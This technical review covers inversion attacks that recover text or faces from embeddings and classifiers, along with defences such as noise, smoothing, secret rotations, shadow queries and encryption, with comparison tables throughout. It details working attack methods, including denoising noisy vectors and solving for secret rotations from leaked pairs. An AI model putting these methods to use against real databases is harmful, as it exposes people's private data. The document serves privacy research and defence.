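A reconstruction can reveal what a text is about while scoring badly on wording. In one Zero2Text example, the original text defined BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The attack returned a different sentence that named BACnet and correctly described its use. The table therefore lists results for content and wording separately, with vec2text for comparison.

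| Attack | What the attacker has besides the target vectors | Queries to the victim's encoder | Wording recovered | Content recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text (Morris and colleagues) | Public text | About 10 million, plus up to 3,200 per vector | 92% of 32-token passages exactly | 89% of full names in clinical notes |
| Surrogate (Huang and colleagues) | About 8,000 leaked pairs and public text | None | ROUGE-L 13 to 22 for an OpenAI encoder | Not compared here |
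| *ALGEN* | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs and public text | None, or one per pair | ROUGE-L 38 to 46 on familiar text, 15 to 22 on MS MARCO | Named-entity F1 of 20 to 24 on familiar text |
| ZSInvert (Zhang and colleagues) | A language model | Repeated queries for each vector | An approximate text | Used on vec2vec's translations, below |
| Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues) | A language model and a local encoder | About 2,180 per vector | ROUGE-L 17 to 26 | Some names and topics, in examples |
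| Vec2vec (Jha and colleagues) | Another encoder, public text and at least about 50,000 stolen vectors | None | Loose paraphrases | A correct topic for 24% to 37% of tweets; some information from up to 80% of emails |

Attacks that need few or no queries matter most for databases built with a private or commercial encoder, since a thief can run a known open encoder as often as they like.

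## Defences and the attackers they assume

Every defence against inversion takes something away from the attacker, such as a usable gradient, feedback from queries or an exact copy of a vector. Many do well in tests mainly because the attack wasn't designed with them in mind. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the system uses and changes the attack to suit it, so doing well against one is much better evidence of privacy.

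| Defence | What the attacker loses | What an adaptive attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier to depend less on its inputs | Visible detail in reconstructions | A retuned search |
| Blocking gradients | A direction to follow | Another loss function, larger steps or queries |
| Smoothing a classifier's labels | Label changes near an image | A surrogate model |
| Adding noise to embeddings | The exact vector | A denoiser |
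| Secret transformations | The encoder's usual vector space | Leaked pairs |
| Shadow queries | The document's own vector | Combining several vectors |
| Encryption and access control | The vector | Stealing a key or an account |

### Training a classifier to reveal less

Three training methods are meant to weaken the link between a private photograph and what the network computes from it. MID penalises outputs that carry a lot of information about the photograph. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the photograph and the hidden layers. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on other data and uses the private photographs to adjust only some of its weights.

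Torp and colleagues argue that these methods work for a different reason. They measured dependence with HSIC, the score that BiDO tries to reduce, at four points in networks trained on FaceScrub. TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy from 88% to 19%, yet its HSIC scores were almost the same as an undefended network's. They then retuned BiDO so that its first three scores fell from about 74 to below 10, but attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

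This is good evidence that HSIC is a poor guide to privacy, but weaker evidence that information doesn't matter. In the retuned network, the HSIC score jumped from 9 at the third point to 72 at the fourth. The later layers are computed from the earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the photograph, and HSIC must be measuring something other than the amount of information.

The experiment with deleted pixels is also hard to interpret. Attack accuracy was 59% for a network trained on about 2% of the pixels, compared with 63% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. The attacker's generator can produce complete faces by itself, so it may have filled in the deleted pixels.

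Torp and colleagues' explanation is that the defences push networks towards patterns too faint for people to see. This should make the networks easy to fool with tiny changes to an image, and the tests showed that it did. Changes of at most 0.0005 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 90%, BiDO's from 93% to 85%, MID's from 95% to 77% and TL-DMI's from 91% to 0%. Attack accuracy fell in the same order, from 88% for the undefended network to 78% for BiDO, 39% for MID and 19% for TL-DMI. A formula that used ordinary accuracy and three measures of robustness explained about 93% of the variation in attack accuracy, but it was fitted to only 18 networks.

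To test the explanation directly, they developed anti-adversarial training. The method takes a photograph x of one person, finds a tiny change δ that makes the network name someone else, y′, and trains the network to give that wrong name. It minimises

L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′),

where L is the usual training loss, y is the right name and λ sets how strongly the network learns to rely on the faint patterns. The researchers trained ten networks and randomly chose five for this treatment, which produced the fall in attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5% mentioned earlier. The random choice makes it clear that the treatment caused the drop. It doesn't prove that faint patterns were the only reason, because the treatment could also have made the attacker's search harder in other ways.

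This defence leaves a network that anyone can fool by making invisible changes to an image. That might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a face recogniser that unlocks doors.

### Retuned attacks on defended classifiers

Other defences interfere with the attacker's search. NegLS changes the training labels, which weakens the gradients an attacker follows. Trap-MID trains the network to respond to a hidden pattern, so the search finds the pattern instead of the face. Torp and colleagues had expected such defences to avoid the trade-off between privacy and robustness.

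In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested these defences with the larger steps and alternative loss functions described earlier. The table shows attack accuracy on ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Standard PPA | Best retuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
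| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

After retuning, the attack did better against Trap-MID than the standard attack did against a network with no defence. The gradients under NegLS, which had looked like one of the strongest defences, visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth even while the standard attack was failing. Most of the apparent protection came from a search that stopped too early. The effect of retuning varied with the data, and on CelebA it raised attack accuracy against NegLS only from 34% to 36%.

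Anti-adversarial training withstood the retuned attack, but the retuning was generic. An attacker who tailored the search to this defence might do better.

When the attacks were retuned, the networks that leaked least were generally the easiest to fool with disguised inputs, including those with gradient-blocking defences. A developer may therefore have to choose between resisting inversion and resisting such inputs. The evidence comes from face classifiers and attacks that use image generators, and even in the best fit, robustness explained only about three-quarters of the variation. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence could avoid the trade-off.

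### Blocked gradients in quantised models

Quantisation can block gradients as a side effect, as it did in the two 8-bit palmprint classifiers described earlier. Liu and Zhu also ran query attacks on separately quantised versions of another palmprint classifier.

| Precision | Ordinary accuracy | Attack with scores | Attack with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
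| 6-bit | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |

The label-only attack succeeded against 20% of people on the full-precision model and 30% on the 8-bit model. With only 50 people, that is five more successes and could be chance. But nothing in the table suggests that blocking gradients protects against an attacker who doesn't need them. At 4 bits, the classifier became much less useful, while the label-only attack did as well as on the full-precision model.

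Rounding a fixed list of numbers can't add information about the input, but rounding a network's weights changes the calculation itself, so the new predictions don't necessarily contain less information than the old ones. A white-box attacker can also get around the flat steps that rounding creates by treating it as a smooth function when computing gradients. Liu and Zhu use the same approximation to tune their quantised models.

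The tuned 4-bit version reduced the score-based attack's success on palmprints from 54% to 26%, with accuracy still at 96.6%. For an iris classifier, adding a filter that alters the returned predictions cut the label-only attack's success from 63% to 37%, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%. Quantisation can therefore help when developers choose it for privacy and test it against several attacks.

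### Smoothing the labels a service returns

An attacker who sees only labels can still find where the label changes, and the boundary attack by Kahla and colleagues relies on this. *Robust Privacy* hides these changes with randomised smoothing. For each query, the service makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Small changes to the query then rarely change the returned label, much as rounding hides small changes in confidence scores.

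The formal guarantee covers the input to a single query. An input has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R gets the same label. Someone who sees the label and must guess which of two such inputs produced it will be right with probability at most ½ + α/2, which is 50.5% when α = 0.01.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then

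R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.064. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading this distance evenly over a 64 × 64 colour image changes each value by about 0.0006. The guarantee therefore covers images that look identical, not two different photographs of a person. The inversion test also returned a label for every query without checking that the guarantee held, so its results are purely experimental.

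| Protection | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Noisy training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Noisy training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| A random wrong label 5% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |

The smoothed results use 100 copies per query, so each answer takes about 100 times as much computation. The unprotected classifier was right on all 1,000 test photographs, which suggests they were easy. Smoothing might reduce accuracy more on harder ones.

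The noisy training used the standard algorithm for differential privacy, but with ε between about 3 million and 115 million, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. The comparison shows that smoothing worked better than adding a little noise in training, but not how well training with a small ε would have worked.

The attack in these tests used its recommended settings. An adaptive attacker could instead train a surrogate on the smoothed labels, as Nguyen and colleagues did with ordinary labels. *Robust Privacy* acknowledges that smoothing is not designed to prevent copying of a model's overall behaviour. An attacker with the weights could also run the model without smoothing.

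Smoothing can also protect someone's input to the model. In a test on insurance records, the attacker knew everything about a person except their age, and saw that the model had labelled them high-risk. The attacker could then narrow the person's age to a range with a median width of 23.5 years. Heavy smoothing increased the median width to 30.0 years but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%.

### Training an encoder to hide words

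An embedding is harder to protect than a label because search depends on the embedding's detail. Song and Raghunathan tried adversarial training, in which an encoder is trained alongside a simulated attacker. The attacker learns to predict a sentence's words from its vector, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail and still give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. A weight in the training objective sets the balance between the encoder's two goals.

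As the privacy weight rose, inversion success fell for both encoders, with the largest drops for white-box attacks. The encoders also did somewhat worse on four text-classification tasks, especially the LSTM, which needed a heavier weight. Hiding the author of a sentence hurt task performance much less than hiding its words, presumably because the tasks depended on the words but not on who wrote them.

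These tests predate vec2text, which recovers far more from ordinary encoders, so the defence might work less well against it. The defence also requires a new encoder, so the owner of an existing database would have to embed every document again.

### What differential privacy covers

Differentially private training limits how much any one training record can affect the encoder's weights, so the encoder would be much the same without any one contributor's record. This guarantee doesn't cover messages that someone embeds later, because it places no limit on how much the encoder's output reveals about its input.

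An extreme example is an encoder that replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet, so that "cab" becomes (3, 1, 2). It has no training data, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, but anyone can still read the message from its output.

To protect the message, the system has to randomise the embedding itself. Local differential privacy is the matching guarantee. If n is the random noise, then for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible vectors,

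Pr[φ(x) + n ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[φ(x′) + n ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy with a small ε, a thief could hardly tell whether an embedding came from a medical question or a soup recipe, but a search engine couldn't either. Embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5 in every coordinate. With 768 coordinates, the noise would be about 200 times as long as the embedding. The problem was milder in the warfarin trial, where the noise that protected patients made the model less useful.

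Metric differential privacy is a weaker guarantee. It lets the output probabilities for two texts differ more when their embeddings are further apart, replacing the bound e^ε with e^(ε·D), where D is the distance between the embeddings. With ε = 10, the bound is 2.7 for texts that are 0.1 apart but about 22,000 for texts that are 1 apart. This could hide which of two similar illnesses a message mentions without hiding that the message is about illness.

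Either guarantee weakens each time the system releases a new noisy copy of the same text, since a thief could average the copies. The system should therefore add noise once and store the result.

### Small amounts of noise and a denoising attack

Most tests of embedding noise add far less noise than a strong privacy guarantee requires, usually with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. Feng, Ma and colleagues measured the effect of noise on search and on vec2text in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), using scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens. They scored search with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

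| Noise per coordinate | Search quality (NDCG) | Vec2text's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 1 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 looks like a good compromise here. On nine other collections, it changed NDCG by less than 0.01. But the attacker's models were trained on vectors without noise, so the test didn't involve an adaptive attacker.

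The noise also hides less than its size suggests. It moves a 768-number vector by about 0.28 overall, but typically by only about 0.01 in any one direction. When an attacker chooses between two candidate texts, only the noise along the line between their embeddings matters. If the embeddings are D apart and the texts are equally likely, the attacker chooses wrongly with probability Φ(−D/2σ), where σ is the noise's standard deviation in any one direction and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.01 and D = 0.1, which is a cosine similarity of 0.995 for vectors of length 1, that probability is about 3 in 10 million. An attacker who can run the encoder and has a shortlist of likely messages could therefore pick the right one almost every time.

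*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested an attacker who has no shortlist and sees only noisy vectors, even for their own queries. Both the stolen vector and the embedding of each Vec2text guess are then noisy. The difference between them contains about 0.39 of noise instead of 0.28, which misleads the corrector.

Their attack cleans both vectors before comparing them. Normally, training a denoiser h requires clean examples. A formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate avoids this when the noise is Gaussian with a known σ. For a noisy vector v with d coordinates, the denoiser's squared error has the same average as

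‖h(v) − v‖² + 2σ² · div h(v) − dσ²,

where div h(v) measures how strongly the denoiser's output responds to its input. The clean vector doesn't appear, so the attacker can minimise this without ever seeing one.

For example, suppose each vector is a single number, the noise has variance 1 and the noisy numbers have an average square of 5. The denoiser multiplies each number by a. The formula's average is then 5(1 − a)² + 2a − 1, which is smallest at a = 0.8. This is the correct multiplier because four fifths of the average square comes from the original numbers and one fifth from the noise. An attacker who doesn't know σ can estimate it by submitting the same text several times.

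The table shows results for GTR-base with noise of 0.01, on texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 63 | 87 |
| Vec2text trained without noise | 13 | 50 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 58 |
| Vec2text with the denoiser | 49 | 77 |

The denoiser recovered most of the performance the attacker had lost to the noise. Doubling the noise to 0.02 without retraining the attack lowered BLEU only to 40, and Feng and colleagues found that this much noise already harms search. On medical exam questions from outside the training data, the attack scored 49, compared with 67 without noise.

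The denoiser is the only part of the attack that learns from noisy vectors alone. To train the other parts, Wang and colleagues used up to seven million texts paired with their noisy vectors, so the attacker needs many queries. An attacker with that much access could probably do even better by averaging repeated noisy embeddings of the same text. Averaging 100 of them cuts the noise to a tenth, which would provide nearly clean training examples.

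### Secret transformations

Another approach disguises the vectors but still allows search. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. Feng and colleagues point out that rescaling the vectors to length 1 undoes the multiplication. If the secret number is 5, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4), and dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

A secret rotation is harder to undo. If Q is a rotation matrix, then

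(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b,

so search works exactly as before as long as the system rotates queries and documents in the same way. But an attacker with leaked pairs can solve for Q with least squares, the method *ALGEN* uses to translate between encoders. For 768-number vectors, 768 independent pairs determine Q exactly. Someone who can query the system and see rotated vectors doesn't even need to find Q, because they can train vec2text on those vectors as if they came from a new encoder.

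An attacker with neither pairs nor queries can still use the distances between vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Vec2vec uses such patterns to align two encoders, so it might also work on a large rotated database. A secret rotation mainly hinders thieves who have only the stolen vectors, and too few of them for this alignment.

### Replacing documents with shadow queries

Feng and colleagues' own defence stores query vectors instead of document vectors. For each document, a language model writes ten short "shadow queries" that someone might use to find it. The system embeds these queries, shuffles their vectors among those of other documents' queries and keeps a separate list linking each vector to its document. A search finds the closest shadow query and returns the document it belongs to.

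Across ten collections, the change in NDCG ranged from −0.075 to +0.038. The system has to store ten vectors per document and run a language model once for each. User searches still go to the database as ordinary embeddings, so the defence protects documents but not the people searching them.

Feng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the method and has the same language model. Starting from one stolen vector, this attacker takes the nine most similar vectors, inverts all ten with vec2text and uses the language model to reconstruct the document from the results. The average ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words regardless of order, was 34, compared with 27 for an attacker who inverts a single vector. Without a defence, scores ranged from 69 to 98.

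A thief who also steals the list linking vectors to documents could do better, because they wouldn't have to guess which vectors belong together. The score also understates how much the attacker learns. A shadow query for a patient's letter might be "Maria Lopez epilepsy diagnosis", which shares few words with the letter but reveals that she has epilepsy. In the experiment, a document's shadow queries together contained 48% to 80% of its tokens. Good shadow queries have to cover what a document is about, so this defence protects wording better than content.

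### Encrypted search and access control

Encrypting the database files prevents a thief who copies them without the key from reading the vectors. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the vectors to search them, so an insider or an intruder on the running server can still read them.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user encrypts a query vector, the server computes its encrypted similarity to every stored vector, and only the user can decrypt the scores. This hides the search from the server. To hide the documents as well, their owner must encrypt the stored vectors. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing a query with a million 768-number vectors takes 768 million multiplications, and each is much slower on encrypted numbers.

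Unlike secret scaling, sound encryption still works when the attacker knows the method but not the key. But it doesn't stop a legitimate user from running many searches and studying the results, which is how Raelijohn and colleagues identified encoders.

For access control, the simplest rule is to give vectors the same permissions and deletion dates as the text they came from, including in backups and query logs. An employee or supplier with permission to read the vectors can still try to invert them.
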